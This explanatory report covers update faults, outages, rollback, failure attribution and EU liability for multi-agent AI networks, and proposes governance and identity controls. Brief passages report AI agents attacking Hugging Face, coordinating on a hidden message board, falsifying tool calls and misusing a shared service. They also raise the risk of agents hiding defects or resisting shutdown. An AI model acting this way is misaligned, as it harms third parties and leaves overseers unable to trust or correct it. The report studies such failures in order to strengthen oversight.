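The reasoning change and the clearing fault overlapped for nearly two weeks, and the word limit arrived six days after the clearing fault ended, so users saw what looked like one long, uneven decline. The clearing fault was particularly hard to find, and identifying its cause took more than a week. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and it had gone unnoticed in human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes also made it harder to reproduce, one of which suppressed it in most command-line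 sessions.

When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related repositories, the model found the fault, while Opus 4.6 did not. Better reviewers may therefore catch more such faults, provided they can see the other components a change affects.

### CrowdStrike and Google Cloud

In July 2024, flights were grounded by a faulty update from CrowdStrike, whose security software monitors Windows computers for attacks. The update was a file of detection rules. One rule used a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing input crashed the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never looked for it.

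CrowdStrike released the file based on a test in March, an automatic validator and successful releases of similar files in April. The validator wrongly assumed that the program would supply all 21 inputs. The March test result was still valid, but it provided no evidence about a rule that used the 21st input. CrowdStrike also did not release such files in stages, which would have limited the number of computers that crashed.

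Google Cloud released the code that caused its 12 June 2025 outage in stages, but the staged rollout did not expose the fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a customer, reproduces Google's report. On 29 May, Google began installing the code, region by region, in the service that checks whether requests are within customers' limits. The faulty part ran only when it met a certain kind of policy data, and none arrived during the rollout. On 12 June, someone entered a policy with blank fields. The system copied it around the world within seconds, which triggered the faulty code and crashed the service in every region.

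Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty part within 40. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs overloaded a database.

In both cases, data changed how the program behaved, but the company distributed it far more freely than code. Prompts, lists of approved suppliers and shared notes are the same kind of data in an AI network. An operator that releases models carefully but copies a new instruction to every agent at once has much the same weakness.

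### Pinning a version

A company can prevent some unannounced updates by pinning its components, which means requesting a named version instead of the provider's latest. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends also recording the model's identifier with every decision, so engineers can tell which version made it. The company should also keep fixed copies of its prompts, tool settings and harness.

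Pinning would have helped with only some of Anthropic's problems. A company that called the models directly and ran its own harness avoided all three product changes in 2026. The 2025 serving faults could still affect a company that had pinned Sonnet 4, because they arose in the servers, not the model. Chishti and colleagues may have seen this when database code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could also explain the difference.

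Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so pinning mostly postpones updates. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever the provider releases a new version of its underlying model, until the agent has passed its tests again and its monitor has a new baseline of normal behaviour. This is sensible for a single high-risk agent, but in the purchasing network it could stop all six components on a day the provider chooses. Pinning lets the manufacturer test the new model while the old one keeps working.

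### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the operator gives an update to a small group of components, called a canary, and watches it for a set time before extending the update to larger groups. Each stage needs a condition that stops the release automatically, such as a rise in rejected orders.

The rarer a fault is, the longer a canary has to be watched to find it. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 agents that each perform 60 actions an hour, a canary of ten agents performs 600 actions an hour. If an update causes a harmful action once in 10,000, the company needs a sample of about 30,000 actions, the same as for random checks, so it has to watch the canary for 50 hours. During that time it should expect about three harmful actions, compared with 300 if every agent had received the update.

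Even a long wait won't expose a fault if the canary never runs under the conditions that trigger it, as Google found. The company should therefore test the canary with rare cases, such as blank fields, very long requests and sessions that have been idle for hours.

Some faults appear only after the checks have finished. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how incompatible settings passed every stage of a release at Microsoft on 29 October 2025. The servers accepted the settings, reported themselves healthy and crashed later, during a clean-up task. Microsoft has since made servers finish processing new settings before they report success.

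A half-finished release can also confuse the people investigating a fault. In November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was gradually changing permissions in a database. Every five minutes the database produced a file for a machine-learning model that detects bots. Cloudflare (2025) explained that the file was good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. The network therefore repeatedly failed and recovered, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

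Releasing whole configurations of an AI network is usually simpler than releasing single components. If an operator has divided its service into cells, it can update everything in one cell and leave the others unchanged. Only two configurations then run at once, and each request stays within one of them. A notes file shared by all the cells would break this separation, because agents in the old cells would read what agents in the updated cell had written.

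### Testing the live network

Tests before release cannot detect faults that arise later, so some tests have to run on the live system. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to evaluate its production systems continuously. The manufacturer could do this by sending 100 test orders with known answers through the network each day. The payment tool would be set to discard these orders, and the agents would be unable to add them to the shared notes. With a large enough baseline, the manufacturer could confirm a fall in correct answers from 80% to 70% in about three days, but confirming a fall to 77% would take a month.

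Real outcomes can reveal problems sooner than test scores. Staff can report odd orders, and the company can count cancellations, supplier complaints and corrections. User reports led Anthropic to its faults in both years. Each report should include the time and the versions in use, so that engineers can compare it with a single list of recent changes. That list has to include routine changes, such as a new way of balancing load.

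Once the company has found a failure, it needs to check that a correction works. Running the task again may not reproduce the failure, since the model's output varies and prices or files may have changed. *Chronicle* (2026) instead replays a recorded run and changes one component while holding the rest fixed. This works as long as the changed component makes the same requests as the original. If a new buying agent sends a supplier a different question, the recording contains no answer to it.

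### Why going back may not restore the old state

To roll back a release, the operator stops it, restores the previous version and its matching settings, restarts any components still using the new version or settings, and tests the result. If the operator has updated other components in the meantime, the restored version may be running in a configuration that has never existed before, so the old test results do not automatically apply.

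Rollback also requires an intact previous version. Microsoft's system kept a copy of the last settings known to work, but in October 2025 the faulty settings passed all the checks and replaced that copy. Reloading hundreds of thousands of customers' settings after the crash took about four and a half hours. Keeping several dated copies is safer than keeping a single copy that is overwritten whenever an update appears to succeed.

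Restoring the right file does not always end an outage. Cloudflare installed a good file about three hours after its November outage began, but took more than two and a half hours longer to restart services, deal with a backlog of login attempts and return everything to normal. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed the computers that had to receive the correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows computers whose CrowdStrike software was online was more than 97% of its pre-update level after five days and about 99% after ten, but these figures include computers that never crashed.

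Persistent memory also makes AI agents harder to roll back. Suppose a faulty buying agent adds 30 notes to the shared file and sends 12 orders before its previous prompt is restored. The notes and orders remain, and the restored agent reads the notes and may repeat the faulty version's mistakes. OpenAI had the reverse problem in July 2026, when it rebuilt a shared service but kept a model that had learned to misuse it.

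The company could also restore Monday's copy of the notes file, but this would delete correct notes from other agents. If every note records which version wrote it and which earlier notes it relied on, staff can instead remove the 30 suspect notes, recheck anything based on them and keep the rest.

Restoring a stored copy cannot reverse an action outside the network. The manufacturer has to recover any payments, correct whatever it told people in the meantime and ask suppliers to cancel the 12 orders. Engineers call these compensating actions, and they may cost money or fail. For example, a supplier that has already shipped the filters may refuse to take them back. Updates that affect irreversible actions therefore need more testing before release than updates that affect drafts.

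### Slower updates and urgent fixes

A slow release is harder to justify when attackers are already exploiting the fault that an update corrects. Suppose attacks cost an expected €1,000 for each hour that the whole network lacks the fix. Releasing the fix evenly over six hours leaves half the network exposed on average, which costs about €3,000. If the fix has a 1% chance of causing €500,000 of damage, and a gradual release would prevent 80% of that damage, the gradual release saves an expected €4,000 and is worth the delay. If attacks cost €10,000 an hour, the same release costs €30,000 and is too slow. A 30-minute release would cost €2,500, which is still worthwhile if it catches most of the serious faults in the fix.

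Cloudflare had an outage on 5 December 2025 while protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a widely used tool for building websites. It released the protection gradually, but when an internal testing tool proved incompatible, engineers switched the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reported that this triggered an old fault and caused a 25-minute disruption for customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. Switching off the tool had no effect on customers' security and could have waited, so the outage is not a clear case against fast security fixes.

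The engineers had used an established emergency switch, but they had never applied it to that type of rule. A stop mechanism is also software, so operators have to test it again when they change what it controls.

Companies can release different kinds of changes at different speeds. Tiwari and colleagues report that at Azure Front Door, new code takes two to three weeks to roll out and daily security data gets more than 12 hours of observation. Customers' own settings used to reach the whole network in five to ten minutes, but Microsoft slowed this to about 45 minutes after the October outages. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that most internal configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic rollback, and that servers keep their old settings if they cannot read the new ones. Staged releases can still be frequent, as one Cloudflare service started more than 50 in a week.

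Releasing a change in stages can cause new faults. After Google promised to spread policy data gradually, Hochstein (2025) asked in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* whether a future outage would come from regions holding different data. A similar fault could occur if two buying agents followed different spending rules during a release.

An overseer can often contain a problem first, then take the time to test a fix. If the manufacturer learns that malicious spreadsheets can mislead its buying agents, it can block spreadsheets at once, have staff enter urgent prices by hand, and test the corrected agent on one cell before releasing it to the others. The block delays some orders, and the company should first try it on one agent for a few minutes.

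## Accountability for outcomes that many components produce

After a company contains a failure, it still has to tell the people who were harmed what happened, and somebody has to compensate them. Both are difficult when several components and companies contributed to the harm.

Suppose the maintenance team asks the purchasing network for "filters for the spray booth, usual size". The booth needs carbon filters, which absorb paint vapour, but the request doesn't name the type. The buying agent used to look up the type in earlier orders. After the provider updates the model, the agent starts choosing the cheapest filter of the right size unless the request names a type. The cheapest one stops only dust. The reviewing agent should check the type against the company's equipment list, but it compares only size, quantity and price. The wrong filters go into the booth, and a painter breathes in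 vapour and falls ill.

### Four questions about one order

Asking who was "responsible" for the painter's illness can mean any of four things:

| Question | What it asks | In the spray-booth case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | Which events made a difference? | The vague request, the update and the missed check |
| Duty to explain | Who must give an account? | The company to the painter, and the provider to the company if their contract requires it |
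| Moral responsibility | Who deserves blame? | It depends on what each person knew and could have done |
| Legal liability | Who must pay? | It depends on the law and the contracts, and the answer may be someone who did nothing wrong |

An AI component can cause an outcome but cannot be held accountable for it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that human buyers who skip a safety check may lose their jobs, and that knowing this affects how they act. Engineers can retrain an agent or restrict its access, but the agent has no career to protect. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben doubts that giving agents something to lose would help, because an agent with a strong drive to keep its authority might hide defects or resist shutdown.

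### When the "but for" test fails

Courts commonly begin with the "but for" test, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the spray-booth case, the vague request, the update and the missed check all count as causes under this test, which does not rank them by importance.

The test fails when either of two faults was enough to cause the outcome. Suppose instead that the request wrongly named dust filters, and that the update made the agent choose the cheapest filter whatever the request said. Correcting either fault alone would not have prevented the error, because the old model would have followed the wrong request and the new one would have ignored a correct request.

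| Would the wrong filters still have gone into the booth without it? | Original case | Two faults that were each enough |
|---|---|---|
| The fault in the request | No | Yes |
| The update | No | Yes |
| The missed check | No | No |

By the "but for" test, the missed check is now the only cause, because correcting only the wrong request or only the update would not have protected the painter. Yet without those two faults, the reviewing agent would have had nothing to catch. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), which counts an event as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. The wrong request and the missed check were enough together, but neither was enough alone. The same is true of the update and the missed check, so all three are causes.

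### Many hands

Finding the causes does not settle who deserves blame. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and each deserves blame only for their own contribution and only if they could have acted differently. If every contribution looks small or reasonable on its own, nobody seems to deserve blame for the whole, even when the harm was avoidable.

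The spray-booth case fits this pattern. The provider released an update that may have helped most of its customers. The maintenance team worded its request as it always had. Whoever set up the reviewing agent may have assumed that the buying agent would get the type right.

Thompson did not accept this as an excuse. He wanted to judge each official on their own contribution, rather than blame only the person at the top, who may have known nothing, or blame everyone equally, which ignores what each person did. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She named three further obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

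### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made a stronger argument about machines that learn in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has two premises.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Some machines learn while in use, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control everything they do.

It follows that nobody is responsible for some of what these machines do. The second premise describes current agents fairly well, because they accumulate notes and can respond differently to the same input.

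The usual reply is that the first premise is false. People can be responsible for how they prepared for a machine's behaviour even if they could not have predicted a particular action, much as dog owners are responsible for keeping a dog on a lead. An organisation can therefore assign duties before anything fails. In the purchasing network, the provider could be required to announce updates, the purchasing manager to test each new version, and the engineer in charge of the reviewing agent to plant faulty orders and confirm that the agent catches them. A manager who skipped the test is answerable for that omission, whether or not anyone foresaw an order for dust filters. DeBardeleben similarly argues that, for companies, liability has to lead to preventive controls and evidence before an agent acts, or it arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact".

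Assigning duties to people works only if they have the time, information and power to perform them. Otherwise the person nearest the failure takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper. Someone may still be harmed even when everyone performs their duties. Then there may be nobody to blame, but the law can still determine who pays for the harm.

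### What a usable record contains

To check whether people performed their duties, an investigator needs a record of what each component did and why it was able to do it. Five items matter most:

| Item | What it records | Use in the spray-booth case |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The instance that acted | Shows which of the four buying agents placed the order |
| Version | The model, prompt and tools in use | Shows whether the update came before the order |
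| Delegated authority | Who let the agent act, within what limits and until when | Shows whether the agent could choose a filter type without asking |
| Inputs | The exact text the agent received | Shows that the request named no type, and whether the reviewing agent had the equipment list |
| Time | When each step happened, on a common clock | Puts records from different companies in order |

A chain of records breaks easily. The filter order goes through five hand-offs between the maintenance team and the supplier. If the company records each of them correctly 95% of the time, and the gaps are independent, the full chain survives in

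0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

of cases. With 20 hand-offs, it survives in only 36%. To keep 95% of five-step chains complete, the company has to record about 99% of hand-offs correctly. Gaps are most likely where an order passes from one company's system to another's. The agents should also have no way of editing the log.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much it helps a failure investigation to have the agents' inputs and general information about the agents' configuration and the system's design. They collected full records of 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had an AI investigator look for the step that made each failure inevitable. It found that step in 30% of runs with the full record, 23% without the configuration and design information, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% without either. Many companies log mainly their agents' outputs, but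 these results suggest that they should also keep the inputs.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

Searching logs by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 184 failed runs, which took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The resulting benchmark, Who&When, tests whether an AI model can name the agent and the step responsible for a failure.

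The benchmark defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is the "but for" test again, and it can fail in the same way. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the later steps continue after the correction. If two agents had independently ordered dust filters for the booth, correcting one order would have left the other in place, so no step would be decisive.

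Different rules can also assign blame for the same failure to different agents. In the original spray-booth case, the buying agent is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' rule because its choice was the earliest agent error. Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if its job was to catch the error, which here means the reviewing agent. Neither rule can be used to blame the provider or whoever wrote the request, because both cover only agents in the log.

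In 2025, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step at fault was right 14.2% of the time. Results have improved a lot since then. Liao and colleagues traced how errors pass from step to step, then asked a model whether repairing each suspect step would have prevented the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five leading commercial models to find the error directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the benchmark's two sets of logs. For the commercial models, it shows the best result among the five on each measure.

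| Method | Agent, longer logs | Step, longer logs | Agent, shorter logs | Step, shorter logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12 | 4 | 29 | 19 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74 | 33 | 67 | 50 |
| Best model tested by Zheng and colleagues | 82 | 39 | 67 | 52 |

The longer logs average 29 steps and the shorter ones nine. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they tested only about 28 of the longer logs. Their 39% is therefore 11 correct answers, and the true rate could be from about 24% to 58%. Newer, stronger models may do better.

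Assigning responsibility for a failure is hard partly because experts disagree about which steps were faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 logs. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them, which is more useful to an investigator than naming a single culprit.

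The labels can also miss causes outside the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw Who&When logs and found that 26 of the 58 longer runs had ended when a provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. For at least 21 of these runs, the labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the coordinator. Some of those agents may have made serious errors earlier, but a company relying on the labels would not have known to check the filter.

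Wang and colleagues also had Claude read 88 of the Who&When runs in full. In 37 of them, it placed the origin of the error before the step the human experts had labelled. This finding is less certain than the crash count because it rests on one model's reading rather than a text search.

### Why some scores are much higher

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *RecordRoute* that their method found the faulty step in 90.9% of runs where researchers had planted an error, and in 27.1% of failures that arose naturally in Chen and colleagues' systems. On agent software missing from its training examples, the method found 49.0% of planted errors, while always choosing the last step would have found 49.4%.

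Planted errors can leave traces that let a model locate the error without diagnosing it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the same benchmark of planted errors. In one of its systems, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on this system's labels scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most nine points.

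The company's failures will be natural ones in its own software, so it should expect results closer to 27% than to 91%. A tool of this kind can still save investigators time by flagging steps to check first. On 126 natural failures with shorter logs, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' tool ranked as most suspicious included the labelled one 78% of the time. That is far too unreliable to decide who pays for the painter's treatment.

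### Testing a suspected cause

Someone reading a finished log can't tell what caused a failure from what merely happened before it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that an investigator should restore the run to a point before the failure, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. In the spray-booth case, this means running the buying agent many times with each combination of model (old or new) and request (the vague one or one that names carbon filters). If the wrong order is common only when the new model gets the vague request, the two faults caused it together.

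The restored run has to match the original closely enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each of 24 snapshots five times. The copies differed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots had not saved the position of the random-number generator. Restoring that position removed every difference. The five copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem.

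The experiment used no language model, and the final score never differed, so the effect on real investigations is unknown. A company that rents its model may be unable to repeat a run exactly, and it can't run the comparison at all if the provider has withdrawn the old version.

### Who may establish the facts

A customer or a victim often cannot investigate a model without the provider's cooperation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let Wijk and colleagues in as outside investigators. They worked at its offices for a total of six days instead of the planned two. OpenAI supplied the data and limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could request more data and often received it, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the research model behind most of the attack.

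The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for the one about whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, how effective the safeguards were, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned corrections were adequate.

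OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings except a description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state whether a redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions. OpenAI removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

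Wijk and colleagues also tested whether their data were complete. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that sent them and estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. Because many transcripts had parts missing, they estimated that they actually had a little over 90%. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so the data they had were not fully reliable.

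These terms were much better suited to studying what the agents did than to deciding who was to blame, because blame depends largely on the excluded questions about training, safeguards and OpenAI's response. An invited investigator can examine only what the host allows, whereas a court can order a party to disclose evidence.

### How EU law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong, and its new Product Liability Directive determines who compensates people harmed by defective products, which now include software.

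| Party | Under the AI Act | Under the Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Must document the model and inform companies that build on it | May be liable if its model is a defective component of a product |
| Deployer | If the system is high-risk, must follow its instructions, assign human oversight and keep logs | Generally not liable as a mere user, but may become liable by substantially modifying the product |
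| Cloud operator | Has no separate role, but must agree in writing what help it gives if a high-risk system relies on its services | May be liable if the product cannot perform a function without its service |

The AI Act also recognises a system provider, which builds a system on the model and supplies it to deployers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that with agents, these parties know even less about one another's work. They also think disclosure duties are too weak to solve the problem of many hands. For example, the provider in the spray-booth case might publish accurate notes on its update without knowing that a customer relied on the old model to look up filter types.

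Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and buying filters is probably not a high-risk use. If the company adapted its agent to screen job applicants, the system would become high-risk, and the company would take on a provider's duties. Anyone who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk also takes on these duties. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. A provider can plan some changes in advance, but it's hard to list everything that a new model might do differently.

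In June 2026, the EU postponed these rules for high-risk systems. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

### Updates and product liability

The Product Liability Directive takes effect sooner and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that claimants have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. The rules cover both installed software and software used over the internet, but exclude free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

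The Directive treats updates as part of the product. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if a defect arose after the product left their control, but they lose this defence if the defect came from an update they controlled or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. A model provider that can change its model at any time would therefore struggle to argue that its responsibility ended at the sale.

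Liability can also pass to a customer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). A firm that rebuilt a purchasing agent and sold it to others could therefore count as its manufacturer. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after the December date may bring an older product under the new rules.

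The painter could claim under the Directive, but success is far from certain. She would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a general-purpose model may not fall below that standard by choosing the cheapest filter after a vague request. She might have a better case against whoever built the purchasing network, because its reviewing agent failed to check the filter's type. If her employer built it, national rules on workplace accidents may matter more.

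The outcome of such a case could depend on records. If the painter shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the defendant does not. People can generally bring claims for up to ten years, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to defend itself.

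The company cannot use the Directive to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim under it. To recover the cost of the wrong filters, the company has to rely on its contracts and national law. A separate proposed directive on AI liability was meant to make some claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

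National rules may also differ at first. By June 2026, only Hungary had adopted a law implementing the Product Liability Directive, and ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had still not published a draft by 4 December. In the UK, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed similar rules for software in October 2026 but does not expect to issue its final report until late 2027.

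Where a claim depends on fault, courts have to decide what fault means when an agent took the action. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should apply objective standards, such as whether the people who designed and used the agent took reasonable care, rather than search for the agent's intentions. Under that standard, a court would ask whether the purchasing company should have tested the new model before letting it order safety equipment.

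Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one agent for liability, which Yonathan Arbel and colleagues address in their forthcoming article *How to Count AIs*. Suppose that after an update, 50 instances of one specification each order the wrong filters for a different company. Under product liability, the errors would probably count as one defect with 50 victims. A negligence claim would require looking at each company separately, because only some of them may have tested the update.

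## Governance mechanisms and who can apply them

Liability rules determine who pays after something has gone wrong. Preventing harm requires someone to impose controls beforehand, and who can do that depends on whose components are involved. The manufacturer can limit its own buying agents immediately, but it needs a supplier's consent to limit the supplier's agent, and nobody has authority over every agent on the open internet. Reid and colleagues' central point is that as common governance weakens, control moves from the deploying organisation to shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action.

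| Mechanism | Difficulty it addresses | Who can impose it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner with authority to stop | Slow or missing response | The deploying organisation | Accounts of incidents, no controlled comparison |
| Narrow permissions | Large blast radius | The deploying organisation | Long use in computer security |
| Contract terms, including notice of updates | Unannounced changes and disputes | The parties, if both have bargaining power | Long use for other services, little for agents |
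| Platform rules | Collusion and overuse of shared resources | The platform's operator | Stock exchanges use similar rules, few tests with agents |
| Agent identity and revocation | Unknown owners and stray sub-agents | Issuers, and every service that checks credentials | Mature technical standards, no widely trusted issuer |
| Shared incident reports | The same failure at one company after another | Industry bodies and governments | Established in aviation, scarce for agents |
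| Supervision of cloud providers | Common-cause failure | Governments | One year of incident data from EU finance |

### Within one organisation

Reid and colleagues want each agent to have an identifiable person who is accountable for its actions, its business process and the limits on it. In the purchasing network, the purchasing manager could own the buying agents and an engineer the reviewing agent. Someone also has to own the notes file and the account with the model provider, which connect all the components. Otherwise, each agent's owner may assume that a colleague is watching the file and the account.

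Owners need information as well as authority. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026, the leaders handling the response did not know about the agents' message board. OpenAI responded much faster in September, but by then it had changed both its monitoring and its rules for stopping, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

Limits on permissions have better support, because a payment tool that rejects large orders works whatever the agents do. But limiting each agent does not limit the network as a whole. If four buying agents can each place an order of up to €5,000 every five minutes, together they can spend €240,000 an hour, so the company also needs a cap on total spending.

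Delegation can make a limit ineffective in the same way. If a buying agent with a €5,000 budget starts ten sub-agents and each inherits the full amount, together they can spend €50,000 without anyone having approved the increase. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's authority at every delegation. For money, this means dividing the budget, so that each sub-agent gets €500.

Some companies respond to these risks by not deploying agents at all. Conventional risk assessment requires a list of everything a system may do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. Reid and colleagues report that many agents stay experimental because assessors will not approve them, and that the usual workaround is to restrict the agent to a narrow procedure. They suggest instead having people approve an agent's plans, or giving it more freedom as evidence of its reliability accumulates, as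 with an apprentice.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) divides such an apprenticeship into four stages, from making recommendations to working independently within set policies. The paper illustrates the idea with an email agent but does not test it. A company that adopted it would have to decide how much evidence an agent needs to move to the next stage. For example, 300 orders in a row without a serious error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, as long as later orders resemble those 300. If the agent's model were replaced, the agent would return to closer supervision.

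### Between organisations

When two companies' agents deal with each other, each company controls only its own side. Reid and colleagues divide the shared framework into the technical systems through which the agents interact and an agreement that binds the companies. For example, the systems can reject messages that lack the required fields, and the agreement can define what counts as an authorised order. Both are necessary because two agents can fill in a "deadline" field correctly and still use it for different things.

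The agreement should also cover updates. At 100 test orders a day, the manufacturer would need about a month to detect a small fall in an agent's success rate. It should therefore ask for at least 30 days' notice of any update, with the old version still available during that time.

Whether a company can get such terms depends on its bargaining power. The manufacturer may be able to demand them from a small supplier, but it will probably have to accept its model provider's standard contract. A regulator can help by making certain terms compulsory for everyone.

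Contracts between companies are a poor remedy when the harm falls on a third party. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after they adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms did not use language models and had no direct channel for communicating. Higher margins benefit the sellers, so no seller has much reason to intervene. The operator of an online marketplace can intervene, because it sees every seller's prices and can suspend agents whose prices move together suspiciously.

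In simulations of shared fisheries and pastures that Reid and colleagues describe, language-model agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource, although a sustainable strategy was available. A company that told its agents to use less of a shared resource would lose out to competitors that did not. The platform's operator can impose a quota on every company's agents. But if the operator also sells its own goods there, an independent party should check that it applies the rules to itself.

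Companies also need to agree in advance how they will respond to an incident together, including whom to call, who may cut which links and what data they will exchange. Competitors can share useful data without revealing their customers' details. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank-messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by exchanging patterns instead of customer records. A prearranged way to compare compromised credentials might have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face identify the agents behind the July attack sooner.

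### The agent-infrastructure proposal

Agents that meet without a contract need some other basis for dealing with each other. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agents, and compare them to roads. Training makes drivers safer, but traffic also needs lights, roundabouts and number plates. Their proposals serve three purposes:

- **Attribution:** connecting an agent to a legally responsible person or company, certifying its properties and giving each instance an identifier.
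- **Interaction:** separate channels for agent traffic, ways for people to intervene, common message formats and means of making binding commitments.
- **Response:** systems for reporting incidents and for undoing agents' actions.

If agents had a separate channel to an online shop, the shop could block them while malicious instructions were spreading among them and still serve human customers. This would work only if most agents used the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting them with faster service and fewer limits than on the human website.

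Some of these mechanisms are useful even if only one company adopts them. For example, a company can review its agents' actions and reverse mistaken ones on its own. But identifiers have little value until other parties recognise them, so a company may wait for others to adopt them first.

Certification can fail even when many companies adopt it. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more reason to want a certificate. Certificates for agents would need independent checks on the certifiers and tests that can verify the certificates' claims.

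The paper is a research agenda. It explains what each system might do and how it could fail, but does not measure whether any of them reduces harm.

### How identity and revocation could work

Suppose one of the manufacturer's buying agents wants to order from a supplier that has never dealt with it. A scheme that combines Chan and colleagues' identifiers with the narrowing of authority that Reid and colleagues recommend could work like this:

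1. An issuer, perhaps a bank or a public registry, confirms that the manufacturer exists and publishes a digital key that others can use to check its signature. Only the company holds the secret key needed to sign.
2. The company signs a credential for the buying agent. It contains the company's name, the agent's identifier and own public key, a limit of €5,000 per order and an expiry time.
3. The buying agent starts a sub-agent to negotiate. It signs a credential for the sub-agent with a limit of €3,000 and attaches its own.
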